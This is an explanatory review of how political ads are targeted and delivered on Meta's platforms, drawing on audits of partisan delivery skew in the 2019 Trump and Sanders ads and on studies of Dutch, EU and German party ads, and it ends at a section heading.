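# Political Ad Targeting on Social Media and Its Effects on Exposure, Polarisation and Voting

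## How political ads are targeted and delivered, and what effects are claimed

Political ads on social media are campaign messages that candidates, parties and pressure groups pay to place in the feeds of services such as Facebook and Instagram. They usually run alongside television ads, post and doorstep canvassing. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) cites a forecast that online ads of all kinds would take 28 per cent of political marketing spending in the 2020 US presidential election, up from 20 per cent in 2018 and 0.2 per cent in 2010.

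Unlike a poster, an ad on a social network can be shown to one person and not to their neighbour. Two separate choices determine who sees it. The advertiser chooses who may see the ad, which is called ad targeting, and the platform chooses which people in that audience do see it, which is called ad delivery. Delivery skew is any difference in make-up between the audience targeted and the audience reached that results from the platform's choices.

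Public debate has mostly been about targeting. In late 2019 Twitter banned political ads, Google announced limits on election targeting, and Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, called for limits on narrow targeting so that a broad public could hear political speech and answer it. But Ali and colleagues pointed out that broad targeting leaves more of the choice of who sees an ad to the platform.

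Most of the research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, so the rest of this section follows one ad through Meta's system.

### Buying the ad

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires a campaign for governor in a US state to complete an authorisation process before running an ad about school funding. The ad must carry a "Paid for by" line naming whoever is responsible for it, and it must not discourage people from voting, a rule that also applies in five other countries. A campaign in the European Union could not buy the ad, because Meta stopped delivering political ads there in response to a new EU regulation on political advertising. Meta's *Prohibiting ads about social issues, elections or politics* (2025) gives the date as 6 October 2025. Only election authorities may still advertise in the EU, to tell people when, where and how to vote or register.

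The campaign supplies the ad's text, a picture or video, and a link. It then has several tools for choosing an audience.

**Detailed targeting** selects people by attributes that Meta records or infers. Meta's *Advanced targeting* lists attributes that include interests, behaviours, life events, schooling and employers. In 2019, advertisers could also target people by political leaning, with options such as "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)". Meta (2021) announced that it would remove options referring to political affiliation, health, race, religion and sexual orientation from 19 January 2022. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) confirmed that "young conservatives" and "Rachel Maddow", a liberal television host, were gone, but found that obvious proxies for several of the other sensitive traits remained.

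A **custom audience** is a group that the advertiser targets using data it supplies. The sources in Meta's *Audiences Overview* include visitors to the advertiser's website and lists of email addresses, phone numbers or names, which Meta matches to accounts. Advertisers can also use the tool to target people who have engaged with their page. For a US campaign, the obvious list to upload is the voter file. North Carolina publishes its voters' names and party registration, so a campaign there can reach registered Democrats without needing Meta to offer a political targeting option.

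A **lookalike audience** consists of users whom Meta judges similar to a group the advertiser has supplied, called the "seed". According to Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, the seed needs at least 100 people. The advertiser can choose the 1 per cent of a country's users who most resemble the seed, the top 5 per cent for a looser match, or another share up to 20 per cent. A campaign that uploads a list of its donors can therefore reach thousands of strangers who behave like donors. An ad that uses either a custom or a lookalike audience is a list-targeted ad.

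Meta removed political targeting options in 2022 but kept both list-based tools, Arab News reported at the time. Labelling an ad as political does not remove any further options. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, by contrast, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products cannot use lookalike audiences or select people by gender.

Next the campaign states its objective. If it chooses link clicks, Meta's system looks for people likely to click; if it chooses reach, the system tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, Facebook uses this optimisation goal "to decide which people get your ad". Finally the campaign sets a daily or total budget, and normally leaves the bidding to Meta. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* explains that the system bids high on impressions (single appearances of an ad on one user's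 screen) that are likely to produce the chosen result, and low on the rest. Meta then charges for impressions even when the advertiser's goal is clicks.

The line between targeting and delivery has become less clear since researchers first drew it, because Meta's system can show ads to people outside the audience an advertiser selects. According to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, the system expands detailed targeting and lookalike audiences for certain goals, including clicks, when this brings cheaper results. Limits on location, age and gender still apply. Meta's *Advantage custom audience* describes a similar expansion of custom audiences, which is on by default for supported objectives unless the advertiser opts out. It is unclear how far these expansions apply to political ads. Meta's help text excluded political ads from the expansion of detailed targeting, but Loomer's *Special Ad Categories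 and Algorithmic Targeting*, a practitioner's account, reports that automated expansion was on by default after a special category was chosen.

### The auction

Once Meta has reviewed and approved the ad, it can compete for screens. Each time a user scrolls towards an advertising slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose audiences include that user and holds an auction among them. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the rule, which in shorthand is:

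total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value appears. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Ad quality reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. Calculating total value as bid times action rate plus quality is a simplification, since Meta says only that the auction multiplies bid by action rate and "takes into account" quality.

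The current descriptions express the same principle in different terms. Instagram tells its users that a "total value score" combines the same three factors, and that the highest bidder does not always win. Meta's guide for advertisers describes an "effective bid", which the system calculates from the bid, the bidding strategy and the probability of the desired result.

The auction can require a campaign to bid more to reach the other party's supporters. In a hypothetical case, a Democratic and a Republican campaign each bid $1 per click to reach the same Democratic user. Meta's model estimates a 2 per cent chance that she clicks the Democratic ad and a 1 per cent chance that she clicks the Republican one. If the ads are of equal quality, the Democratic ad is worth $1 × 0.02 = $0.020 per impression and the Republican ad $0.010. A shoe shop's ad in the same auction is worth $0.015. The Democratic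 ad wins, and without it the shoe shop's would. The Republican campaign would have to bid more than $1.50 per click to beat the shop and more than $2 to beat the Democratic campaign.

Suppose both campaigns target the same 1,000 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The click rates are reversed for the Republicans, and the shop's ad is worth $0.015 in every auction. Each campaign then wins every auction for its own side's supporters and none for the other side's, although neither asked for this split. The click rates differ by only one percentage point, but each auction has one winner, so the ad worth slightly more wins every time.

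In real auctions, an ad with the lower predicted click rate will sometimes win, because rival bids change by the minute, the platform spreads each budget over time, and it avoids showing a user the same advertiser repeatedly. Predicted clicks should also matter less when an advertiser asks for reach, since the desired action is then the impression itself. The auction rule is therefore a reason to expect partisan skew, but it isn't enough to determine how large the skew is.

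There was good evidence from outside politics that an ad's content and budget affect who sees it, even when the targeting stays the same. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought Facebook ads with identical targeting and varied only the content or the budget. Ads about bodybuilding went to audiences that were over 80 per cent men, and ads about cosmetics to audiences that were over 90 per cent women. When only the budget changed, the same ad reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one, which is consistent with some users costing more to reach than others.

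In one test, the researchers used pictures that were more than 98 per cent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but Facebook's software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Its automated classification of the image must have caused the difference, because viewers could not react to a picture they couldn't see. The researchers then ran the experiment with Trump and Sanders ads to see whether delivery also divides by party.

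The system has changed since those tests. Social Media Today reports that Meta launched a larger ranking model on Instagram in late 2025 and credits it with a 5 per cent rise in click-through rates for targeted users. Better prediction of clicks could increase partisan skew if party strongly predicts who clicks, but a rise in click-through rates does not measure skew. The 2019 figures cannot be assumed to hold today.

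After the ad has run, the campaign receives a report on impressions, people reached, clicks and money spent, broken down by age, gender and region. Ali and colleagues found that, as of 2019, the report had no breakdown by political leaning. The candidate for governor could therefore see that the ad did well among women in their fifties around Charlotte, but not that few of the opponent's supporters saw it. Outsiders can use the Ad Library, Meta's public archive of ads. The election dashboard favstats draws on the library's data about how pages target their ads, which Meta publishes only for the past 7, 30 or 90 days. The dashboard carries a warning that such archives are sometimes incomplete.

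### From exposure to votes

Concern about targeted political ads rests on three linked claims. The first is that ads mainly reach people who already agree with them (skewed exposure). The second is that this exposure changes attitudes, typically by driving the parties' supporters further apart. The third is that these changed attitudes affect whether or how people vote. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, Ali and colleagues wrote of the platforms' "potential role in political polarization", but they measured only who received ads, without measuring what anyone thought afterwards.

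Seeing political ads doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes, and a change in attitudes doesn't necessarily change how they vote. A loyal Democrat who sees twenty Democratic ads may keep the same opinions. Another may come to dislike Republicans more but vote as she would have anyway. The direction of any effect on attitudes is also unclear. Ali and colleagues cite a warning from Bail and colleagues that heavy exposure to politicians people oppose appears to make them more partisan. Ads can also affect voting without changing anyone's attitudes, as when a reminder that the polls close at eight raises turnout.

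"Polarisation" can mean two things, and one can change without the other. **Affective polarisation** is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Surveys often ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so a voter who gives her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. **Issue polarisation** is how closely people's policy opinions match their party's. A voter who agrees with half of the other party's policies can still strongly dislike that party.

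Effects on elections also take different forms. **Persuasion** changes what people think of a candidate or policy, and in election studies it usually means changing whom they would vote for. **Mobilisation** changes whether they vote. **Differential mobilisation** raises turnout among one side's supporters or lowers it among the other's, and can leave total turnout unchanged. In a district with 10,000 supporters of each party, 60 per cent of whom normally vote, each party would get 6,000 votes. If ads raise turnout to 61 per cent on one side and lower it to 59 per cent on the other, the first party wins by 6,100 votes to 5,900. Total turnout is still 12,000, so a study that measured only the total would find no effect. Ali and colleagues recount reports that the 2016 Trump campaign used Facebook's targeting tools to try to lower turnout among young women and Black voters.

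Delivery skew makes it more expensive for a campaign to reach people who do not yet agree with it, and cheaper to reach supporters it wants to turn out to vote. Ali and colleagues quote Facebook's advice to advertisers: "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions, so more relevant ads often cost less". So if skew matters for elections, mobilisation is the more natural place to look for its effect, though most of the public concern has been about polarisation.

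Suppose that people who saw a party's ads voted for it more often than people who did not. The ads may have had no effect, because the platform showed them to people who already supported the party. This is **confounding**, in which a third factor, here prior support, influences both exposure and the vote, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. **Random assignment** addresses this by using chance to decide who gets the ads, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The **average treatment effect** is the average change in the outcome caused by the assigned treatment, and an experiment estimates it by comparing the groups. If 61.0 per cent of 20,000 people assigned to see ads vote, and 60.5 per cent of 20,000 people not assigned to see them do, the estimate is half a percentage point. A **confidence interval** gives the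 range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95 per cent. Here it runs from about −0.5 to +1.5 points, so even with 40,000 people the experiment could not rule out either zero effect or an effect large enough to decide a close election.

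## The 2019 test of how Facebook delivered Trump and Sanders ads

In the summer of 2019, Ali and colleagues registered as political advertisers, spent just over $13,000 on Facebook ads, most of them for Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders, and tracked who received them. As far as they knew, nobody had tested whether delivery alone could divide a political audience by party. They released a preprint that December and published a revised paper in 2021. The revision changed a few figures and left out a politically neutral ad that had run alongside the partisan ones.

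The researchers chose Trump and Sanders because, in early July 2019, each had spent more on Facebook ads than any other major candidate in his party. They copied most of the test ads from the campaigns' own ads in the Ad Library, changing the first person to the candidate's name. They made only the ad for Sanders merchandise themselves, because his campaign had not advertised any on Facebook.

### Working out the recipients' party

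Facebook's reports did not show recipients' political leaning, but they broke recipients down by media region, the U.S. local television markets defined by the ratings company Nielsen. The researchers therefore used region as a proxy for party.

The researchers used North Carolina's public voter file to build a Facebook custom audience of 70,000 registered Democrats from the Greensboro and Charlotte media regions and 63,137 registered Republicans from the Wilmington, Raleigh-Durham and Greenville regions. If Facebook reported that someone in this audience had seen an ad in Charlotte, that person was almost certainly a Democrat, and if in Raleigh, a Republican.

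The two numbers differ because Facebook had stopped telling advertisers how many people on a list it had matched to accounts. The researchers instead entered a huge daily budget, such as $1 million, noted Facebook's estimate of how many people the ad could reach each day, and trimmed the lists until the estimates for the two parties agreed.

Regional differences could still skew the results, because if people around Charlotte used Facebook more, every ad would seem to favour Democrats. To correct for this, the researchers built a second audience with the regions swapped, taking Republicans from Greensboro and Charlotte and Democrats from the other areas. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people reached live in Charlotte and Greensboro, whatever their party. The first audience then looks 60 per cent Democratic and the second 40 per cent, so averaging them gives 50 per cent and removes the regional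 effect. The researchers repeated the design with two more audiences made up of different voters.

Even so, a single ad's percentage means little on its own, because Facebook finds accounts for some groups on a list more often than for others. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) audited delivery by race and gender using lists with equal numbers of Black and white people, but the resulting audiences were only 42 per cent Black. Unequal matching could explain the gap. Comparing ads that run to the same list at the same time is more useful, since any imbalance in the list affects them all equally.

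### Delivery by party

Each ad targeted all four audiences on a budget of $20 a day. Democrats made up about 69 per cent of the people who received the Sanders ad and 39 per cent of those who received the Trump ad. The neutral ad, which encouraged people to vote, reached an audience that was 47 per cent Democratic. The targeting, budget, timing and advertising account were identical, so the 30-point gap between the candidates came from the ads and the pages they linked to. Compared with the neutral ad's audience, the Sanders ad's was 22 points more Democratic and the Trump ad's was 8 points less. The test used only one ad per candidate, so the difference in size between these shifts may be due to the particular ads rather than the parties.

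In this first test the researchers asked Facebook to optimise for link clicks, so some partisan skew was to be expected. They also ran the same three ads to donors to the Trump or Sanders campaigns, using federal records of people who had given $200 or more and a list of smaller donors from ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform. Ali and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in delivery between these ads, although a larger skew might have been expected because donors are among the most partisan voters.

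They guessed that Facebook knew too little about these users to predict which ads would interest them, but did not test this. The donor test had two audiences instead of four, so it may have missed a small skew, though a gap of around 30 points would have been obvious. The result means the North Carolina figures may not hold for every list a campaign uploads.

The skew was larger when the researchers used Facebook's own political categories. They bought each ad twice, once for the liberal category and once for the conservative one, so they could count recipients directly. Liberals made up over 60 per cent of the people who received the Sanders ad and 25 per cent of those who received the Trump ad. These categories are Facebook's guesses about people's leanings, so the gap isn't strictly comparable with one based on party registration. *Facebook has already decided how you're going to vote*,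 a news article from Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, wrongly reported that 60 per cent of liberal users saw the Democratic ads. The figure is the liberal share of the people reached.

The researchers then varied the ads, the places and the audience sizes. In all nine combinations they reported, the Sanders ad reached a more liberal audience than the Trump ad. The skew tended to be smaller when the audience had more than 10,000 daily users.

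### The cost of reaching the other side

A campaign that wants to persuade its opponent's supporters could try to buy its way past the skew. To see what this would cost, the researchers asked Facebook for reach instead of clicks. On the first day, the three ads did as follows among conservative users:

| Ad | Conservative users reached | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
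| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

Among conservatives, Facebook charged 22 per cent more for the Sanders ad than for the neutral one, and 13 per cent less for the Trump ad. The pattern was reversed among liberals. The neutral ad cost almost the same for both groups ($12.07 among liberals), so conservatives were not more expensive to reach in general.

The researchers also tested whether a campaign could reach a whole audience if it kept paying. For a week, they ran ads to liberal and conservative audiences of over 30,000 people each, spending up to $100 a day on each combination of ad and audience. They told Facebook to show each ad to each person at most once. They expected each ad to reach almost everyone, but none did. Among conservatives, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad 17,964, which is 18 per cent fewer. (The text of the published paper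 gives the shortfall as "over 20%" for both candidates' ads when shown to the opposing audience.) The neutral ad reached about 23,000 people in each group.

The Trump ad reached 59 per cent more conservatives than the Sanders ad on the first day, but only 21 per cent more over the full week.

The price gap remained at the end of the week, when Ali and colleagues had paid $21 per thousand liberals reached with the Sanders ad and over $40 per thousand with the Trump ad. Facebook spent less than $450 of the $700 available for showing the Sanders ad to liberals, so the Trump ad cost more in total but reached fewer of them. Throughout the test, a campaign paid between 2 and 3.5 times as much as its rival to reach people on the rival's side.

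Each additional person also cost more to reach than the last, presumably because Facebook showed the ads to the cheapest users first. According to the preprint, the Sanders ad reached its first thousand liberals for about $5 and its first thousand conservatives for about $10. Once it had reached 10,000 people in each group, another thousand liberals cost about $15 and another thousand conservatives about $37. The extra cost of reaching a thousand conservatives rather than liberals therefore rose from about $5 to about $22, so a campaign pays a larger premium as it reaches more of the other party's supporters.

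Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, said that two campaigns with the same budget have an equal chance of reaching the same audience through television or newspapers, whereas Facebook charges them different prices (Edelman, 2019, *How Facebook's Political Ad System Is Designed to Polarize*).

Facebook disputed the importance of the findings. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told the Washington Post that it "should not come as a surprise" if ads about a candidate reach people in the candidate's party, because ads should be relevant to those who see them. He added that campaigns can always reach the audiences they want "with the right targeting, objective, and spend". The week-long test partly supports him, since nearly 18,000 conservatives received the Sanders ad. But reaching them cost at least twice what the other campaign would have paid, and a campaign could not see this directly in Facebook's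 reports.

Alan Mislove, another of the researchers, replied that when Facebook optimises for relevance, it also optimises for its own profit margin. According to Northeastern University, he also thought the skew might not matter for an ad asking supporters for money, but does matter for one meant to change a voter's mind.

### Ads that looked identical to users

Users' reactions might have caused the skew. If the first few hundred conservatives who saw the Sanders ad hid it or scrolled past it, Facebook's system could have learned to show it to fewer conservatives. To rule this out, the researchers needed ads that Facebook's software would treat as partisan but users would not.

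The researchers made an ad with a picture of the American flag, a message urging people to register to vote, and a link to a website with an uninformative name. When an advertiser submits an ad, Facebook's software automatically visits the linked page. The researchers set up their server to recognise visits from Facebook's internet addresses. It sent Facebook a copy of the Trump campaign's page for one version of the ad and a copy of the Sanders campaign's page for another. Anyone else who clicked on either version went to a government page about registering to vote.

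The versions ran side by side for two days, each to 3,000 liberal and 3,600 conservative users in the same city. The version that appeared to lead to Sanders's site reached a more liberal audience than the one that appeared to lead to Trump's. Reaching the first 1,000 conservatives cost 1.4 times as much with the Sanders version as with the Trump version, and reaching the first 1,000 liberals cost 1.4 times as much with the Trump version.

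As in the earlier test with near-transparent pictures, users could not tell the versions apart, so Facebook's reading of the linked page must have caused the difference in delivery. Other results also suggest that users' behaviour was not the cause. Ads that ran for only a few hours and drew almost no reactions were still skewed. Free exposure from sharing does not explain why matched ads cost less than mismatched ones, since mismatched ads were shared more often than neutral ads and still cost more.

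It is harder to say how much of the total skew this explains. Both versions reached audiences that were roughly 40 to 50 per cent liberal, so the gap was far smaller than the one between openly partisan ads. User reactions might account for the rest, but the identical ads also gave Facebook's software less to work with, since only the linked page was partisan. In the week-long test, ads with a higher share of likes and loves among their reactions were cheaper (a correlation of −0.91 across a handful of ads). Friendly reactions may have lowered the price, or a candidate's supporters may both like his ads more and cost less to reach.

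Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook's classification of the ad and its linked page is the "primary source" of the skew. The experiment shows that classification can produce some skew, but it did not measure how much of the total skew comes from classification. Facebook's predictions may also depend on how users reacted to similar ads in the past, so those reactions could affect delivery even before anyone in a given test has had a chance to react.

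### How far the findings extend

The researchers repeated some tests with total budgets from $10 to $100 and found similar skews. Budgets this small are common on Facebook, and the researchers cite an analysis which found that advertisers had spent less than $100 on 82 per cent of political ads there. But the tests provide little evidence about a national campaign that spends $1 million a week. The researchers also got similar results from a second advertising account. The results were similar again when they ran the rival ads at different times, so the skew did not arise simply because the two ads were outbidding each other.

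Because Sanders and Trump were easy to tell apart, the tests cannot show whether Facebook would separate the audiences of two moderates or of two candidates in the same primary. The tests also do not cover countries with several large parties.

The test found that 69 per cent of the Sanders ad's recipients were Democrats, but it did not measure what proportion of the political ads in a Democrat's feed came from Democrats. That depends on how many ads each campaign bought and whom it targeted. The researchers wrote of "filter bubbles", but they did not observe anyone's whole feed. They also did not measure attitudes or votes, and a conservative who never received the Sanders ad might have ignored it anyway.

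Researchers placed these ads from an account with no political history, so the results may not apply to real parties' ads. Fabio Votta of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues have since run two tests through real parties' official accounts. Before the 2022 Dutch municipal elections, three parties placed 135 identical ads aimed at nine audiences. The study, *The Cost of Reach*, predicted that parties would pay less to reach audiences to whom their ads were more relevant, but the results did not consistently support this. Votta (2024) reports in *Unveiling the Black Box* that ads cost more for people interested in the environment than for people who weren't, even though one of the three parties was the Greens. The social democrats paid 9 to 11 per cent less per thousand users than the other two parties.

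In a larger second test, *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues had 30 parties in eight countries run the same non-partisan ad, which urged people to vote in the 2024 European Parliament election. Within a country, one party paid up to 27 per cent more than another, but the average difference was 4 per cent. Parties paid only slightly less, and not always significantly less, when the audience resembled their voters in age and gender.

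These differences are far smaller than the twofold price gaps in the American test, but the results do not contradict each other. Votta and his colleagues ran the same message from different advertisers, while Ali and colleagues ran different messages from the same advertiser. The results suggest that partisan content affects who receives an ad, and at what price, much more than the advertiser's identity does. Settling this would require an experiment in which real parties run their own partisan ads to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget, and nobody has yet published one.

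### Broad audiences and the removal of political categories

Ali and colleagues warned that making campaigns target everyone, to stop them speaking only to their own side, can give the platform more control over who sees their ads. Suppose a campaign can afford to reach 10,000 people and targets 12,000, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. At least 4,000 of the people reached must come from each party, because there are only 6,000 in the other. If the campaign targets a million people instead, Facebook's system could show the ad to 10,000 people from one party.

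A larger audience gives Facebook's system more room to skew delivery by party, but in the researchers' tests the skew tended to be smaller in larger audiences. They suggested that a large audience contains enough people on both sides whom Facebook considers likely to be interested, while in a small one the system soon runs out of such people on the opposing side.

Meta gradually reduced advertisers' targeting options, as Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*. Facebook removed 5,000 options in August 2018, including ones that advertisers could use to exclude people by ethnicity or religion, and dropped its "multicultural affinity" groups in August 2020. The largest removal, in January 2022, covered political affiliation, and another followed in March 2024. Legal challenges over discrimination drove many of the changes. Meta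 never published a full list of the removed options.

Sapiezynski, who also worked on the 2019 audit, and his colleagues asked whether advertisers could still reach one party's supporters through interests that have no obvious connection with politics. They uploaded lists of two million Republicans and two million Democrats, drawn from the voter records of seven southern states, and used Meta's own audience estimates to find what share of each group had a given interest. For each interest they calculated

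skew = (r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the share of Republicans with the interest and d the share of Democrats. A score of 1 means that only Republicans have it, and −1 that only Democrats do. Meta's estimates implied that 12.3 per cent of the Republicans and 5.2 per cent of the Democrats were interested in Ted Nugent, a rock musician and outspoken conservative, which gives a skew of 0.40.

They then collected the targeting records of the 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the month before the 2022 midterm elections. Advertisers spent about $3.0 million on ads that excluded people interested in Ted Nugent and $3.7 million on ads that excluded fans of the musician Kid Rock. They spent $1.2 million on ads aimed at people interested in The Shade Room, a celebrity news outlet with a skew of −0.74 and a largely Black audience. These sums cannot be added because one ad may use several interests.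 Among accounts whose political side was known, 47 per cent of the interests Republican-leaning advertisers used were Republican-skewed interests chosen for targeting, and 10 per cent were Democratic-skewed interests chosen for targeting. Democratic-leaning advertisers also favoured their own side, but less strongly.

The study shows that advertisers could still target by party after Meta removed the labels. It is weaker evidence that the removals pushed advertisers towards proxies, because Meta published no targeting data before May 2022 for comparison. Proxies were also imprecise. Most interests were about equally common in both parties, and the partisan skew of an interest explained only about a fifth of the variation in which side spent money on it. Sapiezynski and colleagues also could not tell whether a Democratic group that targeted hunters was trying to win them over, discourage them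 from voting or do something else, because Meta reports targeting by week instead of by ad.

They thought the most practical remedy was to limit political advertisers to a short list of options, such as broad location. But they warned, as the 2019 audit had, that giving advertisers fewer choices leaves more decisions to the platform's delivery system.

### Newer delivery systems

*Who decides which political ads you see online?* (Jensen, 2026) describes two newer parts of Meta's ad system. Andromeda narrows tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand for each user before they are ranked, and the Advantage+ tools can choose audiences and budgets for the advertiser.

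She uses an example from New Zealand's 2026 election campaign to show how hard it is to study their effects. The broadcaster RNZ found that only men had seen 92 of more than 500 ads run by the National Party, and that only women had seen 13 of the Greens' ads. Outsiders can see this pattern in Meta's records but can't tell whether the party or the platform produced it. Researchers have also found gender differences in the delivery of real parties' ads in the 2024 European election.

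Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Trump and Sanders test on Meta's current system as of late 2026. Part of the test could not be repeated in the same form because Meta has withdrawn the political categories. The voter-list method is still possible in principle, but only if Meta limits the ads to people on the uploaded lists. If the automatic expansion of custom audiences were left on, a person who saw the ad in Charlotte might not be on the list, so their location would no longer reveal their party.

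## Who saw party ads in Germany in 2021 and across the EU in 2024

Two studies examined the ads that parties bought, one in Germany in 2021 and one across the European Union in 2024. Both used Meta's public records, which break down each ad's viewers by age and gender. These studies are more realistic than a controlled test such as the 2019 audit, because parties spend far more than researchers do and choose different ads and audiences. But many things differ between one party's ads and another's, so it is harder to attribute a skew in who saw them to the platform. In a controlled test, researchers can isolate what the platform does because they choose the ad, the audience and the budget.

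### Targeting in the German campaign

*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) covers 81,549 ads that the six main German parties and their candidates launched between 1 July 2021 and election day, 26 September. The ads cost about €9.8 million and produced more than 1.1 billion impressions. Each purchase counts as one ad, so a video that a party bought ten times counts as ten ads. The targeting settings for each ad came from a second Meta dataset, available only to approved researchers.

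The researchers called an ad targeted if the advertiser used any option beyond age, gender and location. By that definition, parties targeted 72.3 per cent of their ads, and these targeted ads accounted for 72.6 per cent of their spending. Parties more often used these options to exclude people than to select them, which the researchers took as a sign that most parties started with a broad audience and let Meta's system choose who within it saw the ads. The options included interests such as environmentalism, behaviours such as commuting, and employers such as Ford Deutschland. Parties also limited nearly 89 per cent of ads to particular parts of Germany.

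The researchers read a random 100 of the ads to find out what they were for. Half tried to mobilise voters, 31 tried to persuade them, and only two attacked another party.

### Intended and actual audiences

For each party, the researchers compared the ages and genders it targeted with those of the people who, according to Meta, saw its ads. They weighted each ad by its cost.

The Wasserstein distance summarises the gap between the ages a party targeted and the ages it reached. It is the average number of years by which one audience would have to shift to match the other. Suppose a party aims an ad equally at 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds, but three-quarters of the impressions go to the 30-year-olds. A quarter of the audience is then 20 years younger than intended, so the distance is 5 years. The German parties' distances ranged from 4.6 years for the Social Democrats (SPD) to 6.4 for the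 Greens. Five parties reached a younger audience than they had targeted, and only the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) generally reached an older one.

The parties differed more on gender. All except the Greens reached fewer women than they had targeted. The AfD reached 12.9 per cent more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5 per cent more women and 8 per cent fewer men. The gap was also fairly large for the Christian Democrats (the Union) and the market-liberal Free Democrats (FDP), and smallest for the socialist Left party.

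The Greens get more of their votes from women and the AfD gets more of its votes from men, so the gaps are what one would expect if Meta's system shows each ad to people who resemble the party's supporters. But the gaps are not a clean measure of delivery skew.

The comparison needs a baseline because an ad open to all adults has no intended mix of ages. The researchers do not explain how they divided such an audience among the age groups. If people in their twenties spend more time on Instagram than pensioners do, every party's ads will seem to reach a young audience. That could explain the shift that five parties shared, but not the AfD's shift in the other direction.

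The comparison also leaves out every targeting option except age and gender. A party that targets football fans, or uploads a list of its mostly male members, will reach more men even if Meta's system picks people from that audience at random. Since most of the ads used such options, some of the gender gap probably came from the parties' targeting choices.

### Impressions per euro

The researchers also divided each ad's impressions by its cost to measure how much exposure each party got for its money. The average ad received 126.71 impressions per euro. The Greens' ads averaged 36.18, the FDP's 181.53 and the AfD's 203.49. Bär, Pierri and colleagues concluded that Meta's algorithm favours ads from populists.

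Those averages give every ad the same weight, whether it cost €20 or €20,000. Dividing each party's total impressions by its total spending puts the parties in a different order:

| Party | Ads | Spending | Impressions per euro of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDP | 10,327 | €1.37 million | 233 |
| Left | 2,257 | €0.39 million | 192 |
| AfD | 2,487 | €0.58 million | 151 |
| Union | 15,349 | €2.34 million | 128 |
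| SPD | 12,525 | €1.53 million | 111 |
| Greens | 38,604 | €3.61 million | 57 |

The Greens are still last, but the AfD falls to third. The two methods can give very different results. If a party buys one ad for €10 that gets 3,000 impressions and another for €1,000 that gets 100,000, its ads average 200 impressions per euro, but the party gets only 102 impressions per euro across its total spending. The second figure matters more for whether parties compete on equal terms, because it measures what a party's budget achieved rather than how its typical ad performed.

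Both figures are rough, because Meta publishes spending and impressions only as ranges and the researchers used the midpoints. An ad listed at €0 to €99 counts as about €50, whether it cost €5 or €95. This matters most for cheap ads such as the Greens', which averaged about €93 each, compared with €232 for the AfD's.

The AfD was also a small advertiser, with 6 per cent of the six parties' spending and 8 per cent of the impressions. The Greens accounted for 37 per cent of the spending but received only 18 per cent of the impressions.

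### Whether the algorithm favours populists

The researchers ran two further analyses to see whether differences between the ads could explain the AfD's advantage. The first, a regression, adjusted for features such as tone, timing and how long an ad ran. The AfD's ads still received 149 more impressions per euro than the Greens' and 82 to 100 more than those of the SPD, the Union and the Left, but only 21 more than the FDP's. This comparison does not account for whom each party was trying to reach, because the researchers analysed targeting in a separate regression.

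For the second analysis, Bär, Pierri and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict each ad's impressions per euro from everything they knew about it, including its targeting. The model explained about 40 per cent of the variation. The FDP's ads received 12.83 more impressions per euro than predicted (10 per cent of the overall average), and the AfD's received 2.81 more (2 per cent). Ads from the Greens, the SPD and the Union received fewer than predicted. The researchers describe the AfD's gap as "particularly wide", but the FDP's was more than four times as wide.

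This second test is weak for any party because the model's inputs included the party that bought the ad. If Meta's system consistently favoured the AfD, the model would have learned to predict more impressions for AfD ads, and little of the advantage would have appeared as a gap between predicted and actual impressions.

The German data do not show that the algorithm favours populists. The FDP, which is not a populist party, came close to the AfD on two of the four measures and beat it on the other two. The researchers also treated only the AfD as populist, so they could not separate the effect of populism from the effects of the party's other characteristics.

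Several other things could explain the differences in price:

- **Objective and bidding.** The public records contain neither an ad's objective nor its bid, so the AfD and the FDP may simply have asked for cheaper impressions.
- **Content and engagement.** The researchers suggest that topics such as immigration attract a lot of attention. The auction rewards ads that people are likely to respond to, so this would be a real effect of delivery, but any party with engaging ads would benefit from it. Meta doesn't publish click rates, so nobody outside the company can check.
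- **Settings and timing.** Ads with about 18 more exclusions than average received 68 fewer impressions per euro. Each extra week that an ad ran went with 25 more. Ads also did better early in the campaign, when fewer political ads were competing.
- **The audience.** The researchers suggest that the Greens' voters cost more to reach because they have above-average incomes.

Evidence on which audiences cost more to reach is mixed. *The Cost of Reach*, a Dutch experiment with identical ads, found that women were more expensive to reach than men. If that was also true in Germany, a party whose ads went mostly to men would have got more impressions for its money. But the experiment also found that less-educated people were more expensive to reach, which fits poorly with the idea that the Greens paid more because their voters were well off. People aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach in the Dutch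 experiment, whereas in Germany ads aimed at that age group received more impressions per euro.

A party can get many impressions per euro without reaching many people, because showing an ad to one person ten times counts as ten impressions.

### The 2024 European elections

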